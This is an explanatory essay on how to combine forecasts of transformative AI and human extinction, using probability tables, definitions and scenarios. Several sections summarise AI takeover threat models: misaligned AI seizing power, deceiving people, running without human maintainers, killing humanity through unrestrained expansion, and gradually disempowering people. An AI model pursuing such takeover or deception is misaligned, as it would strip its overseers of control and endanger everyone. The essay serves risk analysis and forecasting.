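# Combining the Probabilities of Transformative AI and Human Extinction

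## The two outcomes and the four ways they can combine

Forecasts about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence often pair the probability that AI transforms the world by some date with the probability that humanity is extinct by then. People who plan around such forecasts may want to combine the two into the probability that at least one of these outcomes happens.

Suppose a forecaster puts a 60% chance on transformative AI arriving this century and a 15% chance on human extinction this century. Adding the two numbers gives the chance of at least one happening only if both cannot happen this century. If some futures contain both, addition counts those futures twice. The chance of both cannot be calculated from these two numbers alone, but it is at most 15%, because every future that contains both includes human extinction.

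T means that transformative AI arrives by the chosen date, and X means that humans are extinct by that date. Both outcomes need to be defined more carefully than they usually are.

### What counts as transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky adds a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a change. It could perform, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Or a technology with AI at its center, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive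 the change directly. The tests for research and jobs concern what AI is able to do, whereas the short definition requires the change to happen. Neither definition requires the change to be good or people to survive it.

T requires a bigger change than readers tend to assume. Chatbots in every office, for example, would not by themselves make T true. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Karnofsky was writing, later reported that most people who read the short definition misunderstood it. It attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but usually means something much smaller.

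A related idea is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, whether or not it has yet changed the economy. Authors disagree about which of the two is harder to reach. Karnofsky thought transformative AI was mostly the looser term, because a system that excelled in a few areas, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses, could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) instead defines transformative AI as doing every economically valuable task better than people do, which is a somewhat higher bar than AGI. It mentions that some prominent figures believe AGI is already here, while its transformative economic effects are still to come. A forecast of AGI therefore needs some adjustment before it can be used as a forecast of T, and the direction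 of the adjustment depends on whose definition the forecaster had in mind. Some forecasts use even narrower tests.

### Extinction and the wider meanings of "doom"

Human extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a forecast sets a threshold such as fewer than 5,000 survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. He distinguishes extinction from a global catastrophe, for which one threshold is the death of 10% of the world's population, a loss that would leave more than seven billion people alive.

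Existential catastrophe is wider than extinction. It covers extinction together with any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including losses that people survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples:

- A nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world.
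- Extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing the date of extinction any closer.

None of these makes X true. Nor does disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future.

People use the shorthand p(doom) for more than one of these outcomes. The journalist Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. The meaning can change even within one paper. Growiec and Prettner introduce p(doom) as typically the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, but when they write out their formula for it, they define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment".

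Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess of around 25% for the chance that an AI takeover leads to literal human extinction. A takeover here means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. If that guess is right, a forecaster who used a p(doom) covering every takeover as the probability that AI causes extinction would be too high by a factor of four. The author describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the factor only illustrates how much the wording of a p(doom) can matter, but the error is easy to make.

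Toby Ord's often-repeated estimate of one in six, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, has changed in a similar way. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports it as the likelihood of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, but Growiec and Prettner report it as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their version narrows the outcome and also moves the date, since a century from 2020 would end in about 2120.

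### Why both probabilities need the same date

The date by which an outcome must have happened to count is the horizon. The probability that something has happened by a given date can only stay level or rise as the date moves later, and it can rise a lot. In a survey of May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarizes, AI experts considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Supposing rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave it 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The event is the same each time, and the horizon alone makes a tenfold difference. (Since the event falls far short of extinction, none of these figures could serve as a probability of X.)

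A forecaster can sensibly combine two probabilities only if they share a horizon. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Combining this with Ord's one in six would count catastrophes up to about 2120 but leave out any transformative AI that arrived after 2036, so the result would not apply to any single date. Either number can be converted to the other's horizon, but only with a further assumption about how the probability builds up over time.

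Some forecasts have time horizons that are easy to overlook. The 25% in Redwood Research's notes covers deaths up to 300 years after a takeover, so it needs adjusting before it can be used in a forecast for 2100. The warnings from Anthropic researchers that Scribner reported in September 2026 concerned the next decade. In the opening example, "this century" means by the end of 2100 for both T and X.

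### Marginal, joint and conditional probability

The forecaster's 60% and 15% are marginal probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of one outcome whether or not the other occurs. The 15% includes every way humans could go extinct by 2100, with or without transformative AI.

A joint probability is the chance that two things both happen. For T and X it is the overlap, the share of futures in which transformative AI arrives and humans are also extinct by the horizon. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another happens, for example the chance of extinction given transformative AI. The usual notation is P(X | T), where the upright bar reads as "given". The multiplication rule in OpenStax's *3.3 Two Basic Rules of Probability*, a chapter from a free statistics textbook, connects the three kinds:

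P(T and X) = P(T) × P(X | T)

For example, if the chance of rain tomorrow is 40% and the bus runs late on half of all rainy days, the chance of both rain and a late bus is 20%. The marginal chance of a late bus may well be higher, because buses also run late on dry days.

Conditional probabilities are easy to mistake for marginal ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure of 10% by 2100 assumes rapid AI progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave 2% for a world of slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant. To get a marginal probability, a forecaster would have to weight the figure for each scenario by how likely that scenario is.

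The direction of the condition also matters, because P(X | T) and P(T | X) are different probabilities and a forecaster can't work out one from the other alone. Few home-cooked dinners end in a house fire, but many house fires start with cooking. Similarly, extinction might be unlikely given transformative AI, while transformative AI might be very likely given extinction, if AI turned out to be the main thing capable of killing everyone.

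### The four cells

By the horizon, transformative AI may or may not have arrived, and humans may or may not be extinct, so there are four possible states of the world. The table shows them, with the forecaster's figures along the edges.

| | Humans extinct (X) | Humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives (T) | Both | Transformative AI with survival | 60% |
| Transformative AI does not arrive | Extinction without transformative AI | Neither | 40% |
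| Total | 15% | 85% | 100% |

Every future falls in exactly one of the four cells, so the cells' probabilities sum to 100%. T is the whole top row and X is the whole left-hand column, and they overlap in the cell where both happen. The forecaster's 60% for T and 15% for X therefore don't have to sum to 100%. The probabilities that an outcome does and doesn't happen must sum to 100%, which gives 60% and 40% for T, and 15% and 85% for X.

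The totals in the margins of the table, called marginal probabilities because of their position, do not determine the four cells inside. The forecaster could raise the "both" and "neither" cells by the same amount, lower the other two cells by that amount, and leave every total unchanged. But once the forecaster fixes any one cell, the totals determine the other three. The forecaster can then answer the colleague's question, because the chance of at least one outcome is one minus the probability in the "neither" cell.

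The categories are broad. "Transformative AI with survival" includes great abundance, but also permanent disempowerment and AI-assisted tyranny, as long as people are still alive. "Neither" includes what Growiec and Prettner call "more of the same", in which narrower AI adds a small to moderate amount to economic growth. It also includes a nuclear war that billions survive.

Natural causes seem to contribute very little to the probability of extinction without transformative AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year, or less than 0.01% over the rest of this century. He also relays a caution that the estimate doesn't account for the fragility of modern civilization. The risk from human-made causes is far harder to estimate. In his review, judgments of the risk from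 engineered pathogens range from "extremely low" to Ord's one in 30 for the coming century. He thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

However, these figures do not translate directly into a probability for the cell. A future belongs there only if transformative AI has not arrived by the horizon, so a cause of extinction unrelated to AI is not sufficient. If transformative AI arrived in 2060 and an engineered pandemic killed everyone in 2090, that future would belong under "both".

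### Exclusive, exhaustive and independent

Three terms describe how a pair of outcomes can relate, and people who combine forecasts sometimes run them together.

Two outcomes are mutually exclusive if they cannot both happen, so their joint probability is zero. Brooklyn College's *Independence and Mutual Exclusivity* gives the example of a single roll of a die, which cannot come up both 2 and 3. Mutually exclusive outcomes can also both fail to happen, as when the die comes up 5, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%.

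Outcomes are exhaustive if at least one of them must happen. For example, the home side in a football match must avoid defeat, fail to win, or both. These two outcomes are exhaustive but not exclusive, since a draw satisfies both.

Two outcomes are independent if learning that one has occurred doesn't change the probability of the other, as with a coin toss and the roll of a die. Independent outcomes often occur together, though calling them "separate questions" can suggest otherwise. The coin lands heads and the die shows a six in one try out of twelve, on average. Mutually exclusive outcomes, if each has some chance of happening, are never independent, because the occurrence of one reduces the probability of the other to zero. For example, a roll that comes up 2 cannot also be a 3.

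T and X are not exhaustive for anyone who thinks humanity might reach 2100 without transformative AI. Independence also looks doubtful. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey rated an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. This evidence is only suggestive, because the catastrophe is smaller than extinction and the scenarios describe the pace of progress up to 2030, not the arrival of transformative AI by 2100. T and X are mutually exclusive if no possible future belongs in the table's "both" cell, so one credible scenario in which transformative AI arrives and humans still die out before the horizon is enough to show that they are not.

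## Scenarios in which both outcomes happen, or only one

A scenario's place in the table depends partly on when AI counts as transformative. The simplest rule is that AI is transformative once it could do the work needed for a change as large as the industrial revolution, even if no one has used it that way yet. Growiec and Prettner also define transformative AI by its capability, but they set a higher bar, requiring that it would fully automate human labor "if implemented".

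A rule that required the transformation itself to happen would give odd results if people died before it did. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for AI and economic growth, including one based on the views of the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that one, the economy grows by 5% a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly kills everyone. One forecaster might say that T never happened, because AI had not transformed the economy before people died. Another might say that human extinction is a bigger change than the industrial revolution, which would make T true by definition whenever AI causes extinction. Under the capability rule, T is true in this scenario because superintelligent AI existed, but it would be false if a much weaker system had killed everyone.

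The comparison also includes a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of AI could raise global output by 7% over ten years. If AI could do no more than that by 2100, and people were still alive, neither outcome would have happened.

### Transformative AI followed by extinction

In the best-known scenario for the "both" cell, a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) takes control and people die soon afterwards. Growiec and Prettner stress that the AI need not be hostile. It might use all the available energy and materials for a goal of its own, leaving people without what they need to live.

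Redwood Research's notes put the chance of extinction after a takeover at around 25%, mostly because of industrial expansion. AIs that built without restraint could boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. The rest of the risk comes from killing during the takeover and from AIs that want people dead. The main argument for survival is that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might keep them alive. The author thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would care at least that much, while a reader who commented on the notes would go no higher than 10–15%. Both numbers are guesses, but under either one, some takeovers end in extinction.

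Extinction can also come decades after a transition that seems to have gone well. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways this could happen:

- The AI pursues a measure of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water. People live well until a new technology allows the AI to stop providing it.
- The AI supplies something that it counts as good for people but that turns out to be lethal, such as a new addictive drug.
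- Rapid growth has side effects that build up, such as pollution or a rising risk of nuclear war, and an AI with fixed goals does too little about them.
- The AI stops working after people have come to depend on it. This might not kill everyone, but if it did, the future would still belong under "both", because T only requires transformative AI to have arrived.

For the side effects of growth, Growiec and Prettner model the hazard, which is the chance per year that extinction happens, given that it has not happened yet. In one version the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth adds the same amount to it every year. If m(s) is the hazard s years after the takeover, the probability that humanity survives for at least t years is

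M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard starts at zero when AI takes over and rises by 0.02 percentage points a year. The chance of extinction is then about 1% within ten years and about 22% within fifty, although the hazard has only reached 1% a year by then. With a horizon of 2100, a takeover in 2050 would therefore have a 22% chance of counting as "both", and a takeover in 2090 only 1%. If people died out in 2130 instead, that future would count as transformative AI with survival in a forecast for 2100.

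Extinction could have a cause unrelated to AI. Growiec and Prettner's best outcome, in which humanity survives indefinitely, excludes all other dangers. They note that even a small constant hazard from another source would make eventual extinction certain, with an expected wait of one divided by the hazard. For natural causes alone, that wait would be hundreds of thousands of years. Human-made dangers such as engineered pathogens could make it much shorter, and transformative AI might increase or reduce those dangers.

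A transformed economy might not need people as workers or customers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human-level AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled human labor. They could extract materials, assemble more robots, build factories and power plants, and make the chips that run the AI. People would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, but the material economy could then expand without them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and become the main consumers. Solar panels replace farmland because machines need power rather than food, and most people starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

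### A taxonomy of AI-driven omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman wrote five such stories for people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They call the killing of all or almost all humans omnicide and classify cases by intent. An omnicide is unintentional if nobody intended to kill, as in the story of the robot economy. They sort intentional cases by who intended the killing, which can be a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Intending to kill only some people is enough, so a war against one country that ends up killing everyone counts as intentional.

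In three of the stories, people use AI to kill. In the story about states, rival countries hand their defenses to automated drone fleets, which retaliate against each other until almost everyone is dead. In the story about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases pathogens after secretly developing a vaccine for its staff. In the story about individuals, small groups who want humans to go extinct rehearse their attack in a simulated world. In the last story, AI systems seize power and keep the survivors content until they have built an economy that doesn't need humans.

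Every AI-driven omnicide fits at least one of the five categories, but a case can fit more than one. If a government and its AI system both wanted everyone dead, the case would fit two. For anyone who needs the categories to be mutually exclusive, Critch and Tsimerman suggest putting each case in the earliest category that fits. States come before AI systems on their list, so this case would go under states.

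The rule lets a forecaster add the categories' probabilities without counting any future twice. It doesn't make a state and an AI any less likely to act together. Because the rule puts AI systems last, their category contains only the cases in which no human intended to kill, so its probability is lower than the chance that an AI intends omnicide.

The stories are illustrations, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities for them. The stories also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which would make X true without anyone being killed. A story's category doesn't determine whether T is true. The companies in the story about institutions have robots that can do almost any human job, so that future belongs under "both". The story about individuals requires very good simulations of the real world, but AI might provide those without being transformative.

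### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the research organization RAND published a study of whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count as extinction. The team considered nuclear war, pathogens, and geoengineering, which here means deliberately overheating the planet.

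The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. An engineered pathogen might be deadlier, but many communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to find and kill them too. The report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, could not rule out extinction from a pathogen but did not settle whether it was likely.

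Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that mass-producing them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

According to the study, an AI that set out to cause extinction by any of these means would need extinction as its objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement matters most for the table, because an AI that could keep its own power stations and data centers going after society collapsed could probably do most of the work that makes AI transformative. So if AI is the attacker, extinction will usually fall under "both".

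The study covers only three means of extinction and mostly considers them one at a time, although the team accepts that an attacker might combine them and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The team concludes that extinction by these three means is implausible unless someone intends it. That conclusion does not extend to the robot economy or to unrestrained industrial expansion, where people die as a side effect. Because the team was looking for a single convincing scenario, the study can't be used to estimate how probable extinction is.

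The Existential Risk Observatory made a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Its example was the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people in a country of about nine million. The example shows that a population can submit after losing very few people, but it gives no reason to think that an AI in control would want everyone dead. An AI in no hurry might also wait until after the forecast's horizon, in which case the forecast should count that future as survival.

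### Transformative AI with survival

The best futures belong in this cell, where transformative AI arrives and humanity survives. In Growiec and Prettner's "cornucopia", people become extremely rich, but AI makes the important decisions. Its goals match human flourishing, and it corrects them as it learns more. Abundance under human control would also belong here, but Growiec and Prettner expect it to be more modest because slow human decisions would hold back the economy. In that case, they expect growth to be faster than without transformative AI, but not explosive.

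Disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden takeover. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI did the work, that need would fade. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that kept humans overseeing every decision would lose out to faster rivals.

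Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, for instance because they own shares or receive a basic income, but their influence shrinks as AI directs more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment clearly counts as survival, but absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. The same process may therefore lead to either cell in the top row, depending on how far it goes and how soon.

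People might not notice that they had lost power to AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a model of how groups make decisions once AI joins them. AI can replace the humans in a decision or become a voting member of the group. More subtly, it can choose which options people see, so they still vote but never learn what it left out. Boudreaux thinks the loss could become permanent because the AIs might not hand power back, people would have lost the skills to take over from them, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly.

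*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques two of the gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled for long enough, people might keep or regain control.

Many forecasters count permanent disempowerment as doom, and Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential catastrophe, but it is not human extinction as long as people are alive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to transformative AI followed by extinction, and a 12% chance to transformative AI followed by permanent disempowerment that people survive. Their p(doom) from transformative AI could be 22%, but only the 10% counts toward the probability that both transformative AI and extinction happen.

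Some futures are hard to classify even with an agreed definition of doom. Under Redwood Research's notes, people who agree to have their minds copied onto computers don't count as dead. If everyone did this and no human bodies remained, it would count as survival under that definition, but a forecaster who thinks of humans as a biological species might call it extinction. If an AI kept a few thousand people alive in a shelter and the threshold were 5,000 survivors, X would depend on how many people the shelter held.

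### Extinction without transformative AI

The simplest scenarios for extinction without transformative AI don't involve AI at all. A large enough asteroid could hit the Earth next year, or a group could engineer and release a pathogen using ordinary laboratory methods. People could also, in principle, carry out RAND's geoengineering scenario without AI. These scenarios count here only if extinction happens before transformative AI is developed, and so prevents it.

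AI can also cause extinction without being transformative. For example, a system might be excellent at one branch of biology but unable to run a company, repair a power station or do most people's jobs. If a group used its advice to develop a pathogen they could not have made alone, and the pathogen killed everyone, T would be false even though AI was essential to the outcome.

In this scenario people supply the intent and do the physical work, so the system needs none of the four things on the RAND team's list. But the group would still have to overcome the obstacle of isolated communities without capable robots. This makes extinction through weaker AI look unlikely, but the RAND team could not rule out extinction by pathogens, and the definition of T does not rule out this scenario either.

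Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI does not arrive. They also leave out deliberate misuse of transformative AI, and acknowledge that the total risk is greater than their analysis suggests.

How many AI-caused extinctions fall outside T depends on how strictly transformative AI is defined. A very powerful system could kill everyone and meet Karnofsky's definition but not Growiec and Prettner's stricter one. Switching from Karnofsky's definition to theirs would move some futures from "both" to "extinction without transformative AI" without changing the total probability of extinction. A forecaster who has only estimated the chance that AI causes extinction therefore can't assume that all of it belongs under "both".

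## Reasons given for treating the outcomes as mutually exclusive

People usually assume in passing that T and X exclude each other, so readers have to reconstruct the argument for it. Sometimes people only hint at the assumption. In *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a forum thread about the charity organization Giving What We Can, one reply mentions a "general tension" between potentially high existential risk and the chance of transformative AI. T and X can both be highly probable, though they may favor different plans for a donor. Someone could consistently give T a 90% chance and X an 80% chance, as long as they gave at least a 70% chance to both happening.

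### Defining transformative AI by its effect on growth

The most serious argument for exclusivity depends on how T is defined. Suppose that T requires a measured effect on the economy, such as a year in which world output grows by 30%, and that any AI able to kill everyone would do so before growth reached that level. Extinction would then leave no human economy to measure, so T could no longer come true, and no future would contain both outcomes.

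Economists and forecasters use thresholds of this kind. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls growth explosive when gross world product rises by more than 30% in a year. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI has "transformative effects" and GDP growth rises to 15% a year. Neither work contains an argument that T and X are exclusive, so that step is a reconstruction.

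Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* gives some support to the idea that disaster would come before growth. It distinguishes what AI can do from its impact on the world, and notes that economic effects may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. In one extreme case it describes, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system suddenly disempowers humanity.

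Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* gives several reasons why AI could take over before it accelerates economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, companies would have to design new products and robots, build factories, and compete with established firms. A political takeover might require much less. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still direct a political faction. Kokotajlo also notes that European empires had conquered much of the world by 1700, while global growth only picked up around 1850, though he warns against relying heavily on this comparison.

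However, Kokotajlo is writing about a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. People could live for years after that point while the economy boomed. In one of his scenarios, an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought outmaneuvers its opponents, and world output later doubles within four years. That growth, about 19% a year, would pass a 15% test, possibly while people were still alive. He also accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. Similarly, machines in the robot economy that Critch and Tsimerman describe could produce enormous growth long before the last people starved. A growth test therefore reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it.

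Even if the disaster always came before any effect on growth, defining transformative AI by growth would not lower the risk of extinction. Suppose the forecaster who gives T a 60% chance and X a 15% chance means by T an AI that is capable of transforming the world, and that in 12 of the 15 points of extinction risk, such an AI kills everyone before it affects growth. If the forecaster switches to a growth test and no other futures are affected, those 12 points move from "both" to "extinction without transformative AI". The chance of T falls to 48% and the chance of X stays at 15%. The two can now be added to give a 63% chance of at least one outcome, the same as before the switch. Adopting the growth test but keeping the 60% would wrongly give 75%.

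The new label can also mislead, because a reader who sees 15% under "extinction without transformative AI" might think of asteroids and pandemics, when most of that risk comes from a very powerful AI.

### Other tests of transformative AI

Most definitions of transformative AI do not require it to have changed the economy yet. AI could meet Karnofsky's test for jobs, or Growiec and Prettner's test of full automation, even if everyone died the next day. Karnofsky's test for research is less clear, because it requires AI that could develop a technology which "ultimately becomes widely credited" with driving the transition, and nobody could give that credit after extinction. This is probably an accident of wording, since *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later essay by Karnofsky, includes a "World of Misaligned AI" in a diagram of where transformative AI could lead.

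A definition of transformative AI can mention growth and still be about capability. Kokotajlo quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who defines it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. The world economy grows at about 3% a year, so this means growth of roughly 30%. Because the definition only assumes that people use the software, an AI that was never deployed could meet it.

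Open Philanthropy has suggested something in between. When it spoke of transformative AI arriving within a few decades, it meant that AI developments might by then have "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, even if most of that impact came later. It compares this to 1810, when the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may already have been more or less guaranteed.

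The table applies these tests to two scenarios in which people die out before the horizon. In the first, an AI could do any job better and more cheaply than people, but regulators keep it out of the economy. World output is still growing at 3% a year when the AI kills everyone. In the second, AI takes over all paid work and output grows by more than 30% a year, but people die out twenty years later.

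| Test for T | AI kills everyone before growth rises | People die out after twenty years of rapid growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do most jobs at about the cost of hiring people (Karnofsky) | Both | Both |
| AI could do every valuable task better than people (Growiec and Prettner) | Both | Both |
| AI would make growth ten times faster if widely used (Cotra, quoted by Kokotajlo) | Both | Both |
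| AI has locked in a change as large as the industrial revolution (Open Philanthropy) | Depends on whether extinction counts as the change | Both |
| World output has grown by more than 30% in a year | Extinction without transformative AI | Both |
| Any of these, and people are alive at the horizon | Extinction without transformative AI | Extinction without transformative AI |

Only the last test makes T and X mutually exclusive in every case, because it explicitly requires human survival. A forecaster can define an outcome this way but should call it "transformative AI with survival", since few readers would guess that "transformative AI" alone implies survival.

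The choice of test can also change the probability of T a great deal. In the 2021 report, published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He described this as roughly a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time, multiplied by a one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows. At those values, two-thirds of the futures with human-level AI fail the growth test. Extinction could cause this, but so could slow adoption or a shortage of physical equipment.

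Rapid growth could also occur without full automation. In the extreme scenario from Jones and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. That would be enough for growth of 15% a year but well short of full automation. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Forecasters at opposite ends of that range would give very different probabilities of meeting any growth test, even if they agreed about what AI could do.

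Some people set a much lower bar for transformative AI. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) describes the term as poorly defined and notes that some use it for changes on the scale of those brought by electricity or the internal combustion engine. AI could have an effect of that size decades before any catastrophe, so under this definition even a test based on measured impact would classify many AI-caused extinctions as "both".

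### Lists of scenarios

Writers on the future of AI often present a short list of scenarios, such as doom, abundance and "more of the same". Only one of them can come true, so extinction and transformative AI may seem mutually exclusive too.

The scenarios in a list can exclude one another even when transformative AI and extinction do not. Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) sketches four paths for living standards up to 2050. In the first, GDP per person keeps growing at its historical rate of about 1.9% a year. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years. The other two are versions of a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence. Either machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends, or they turn malevolent and humans eventually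 go extinct. These last two paths exclude each other, but both involve transformative AI, so the list makes extinction incompatible with abundance but not with transformative AI.

Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, poses a similar choice. He calls the arrival of transformative AI a filter, after which civilization will either strongly accelerate its growth or vanish. Both possibilities come after transformative AI, so the choice is not between transformative AI and extinction. Civilization could also do both, by growing quickly for decades and then vanishing, and Growiec and Prettner later modeled delayed extinctions of this kind. To keep the scenarios exclusive, a list has to classify each future by its state at the horizon, so that a boom followed by extinction counts as extinction.

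The mistake happens when someone assigns probabilities to the list. Suppose the forecaster writes 15% next to "extinction" and 60% next to "abundance", because 60% is their probability for T. That leaves 25% for "more of the same", and the total is 100%. But "abundance" should include only transformative AI with survival. If 12 points of the extinction risk come after transformative AI arrives, the correct figures are 48% for "abundance", 15% for "extinction" and 37% for "more of the same". The forecaster's figure for "more of the same", which nobody estimated directly, is therefore 12 points too low.

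"Abundance" is also a poor name for a category that should include more modest growth under human control and survival in poverty. If the list omits these outcomes, its probabilities should not add up to 100%. If the "doom" category includes permanent disempowerment, as Growiec and Prettner's does, its probability can't be used as the probability of X.

### When the overlap is small enough to ignore

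A forecaster might accept that T and X can both happen but still add their probabilities, arguing that the error is tiny if extinction is very unlikely. The error equals the probability that both happen, which can't be larger than the probability of extinction.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model in which users estimate the probability of each step on the way to a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. One set of sample inputs gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. If that were the chance of extinction from all causes and T had a 60% chance, adding them would give 60.37%. The true probability of at least one outcome would lie between 60% and 60.37%, and no forecast of T is accurate enough for that difference to matter.

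But many forecasters think the risk is much larger. The same article reports a median estimate of 9.15% among reviewers of the argument behind the model, and in the distribution it fits to expert opinion, about one expert in ten gives an estimate above 17%. These figures are for existential catastrophe, so the chance of extinction could be lower, but an error of several percentage points is no longer negligible.

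With more extreme views, the sum can exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Growiec and Prettner made up sets of probabilities to match the public estimates of well-known figures, and warned readers not to attribute the details to those people. In the set for Yudkowsky, transformative AI and doom each have a 95% chance, which adds up to 190%. In the set for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, transformative AI is certain and doom has a 20% chance. If transformative AI is certain, adding any chance of extinction takes the total above 100%.

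The approximation can also fail when extinction is unlikely, if the forecaster cares about the chance that neither T nor X happens. Suppose T has a 97% chance and X has a 2% chance. Adding them leaves 1% for a future with neither. If every extinction came after transformative AI, the correct figure would be 3%. The two-point error is small compared with 97%, but it makes a future with neither seem only a third as likely as it is.

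Small yearly probabilities can also make the overlap between two outcomes seem negligible when it is not. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 forum post about how the charity evaluator GiveWell discounts future benefits, uses a toy estimate of 3.8% a year for the arrival of transformative AI, or a 50% chance within 18 years. Subtracting this from the post's total leaves about 0.6% a year for other upheavals, such as a world war or radically new medical technology. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen in a given year is only about 0.02%, so adding their probabilities introduces little error. Over 18 years, however, the chances are 50% and about 10%, and the overlap is about 5 points. The other upheavals need not involve extinction, but the arithmetic would be the same if they did.

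However small P(X) is, the approximation is useless for judging how dangerous transformative AI would be. If the overlap is zero, P(X | T) is also zero, so the arrival of transformative AI would guarantee that humanity survives to the horizon. A forecaster who ignores a 0.37% overlap when adding probabilities must include it when assessing safety. As the article on the model notes, even 0.37% may seem a huge risk when the outcome is this extreme.

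### The opposite assumption

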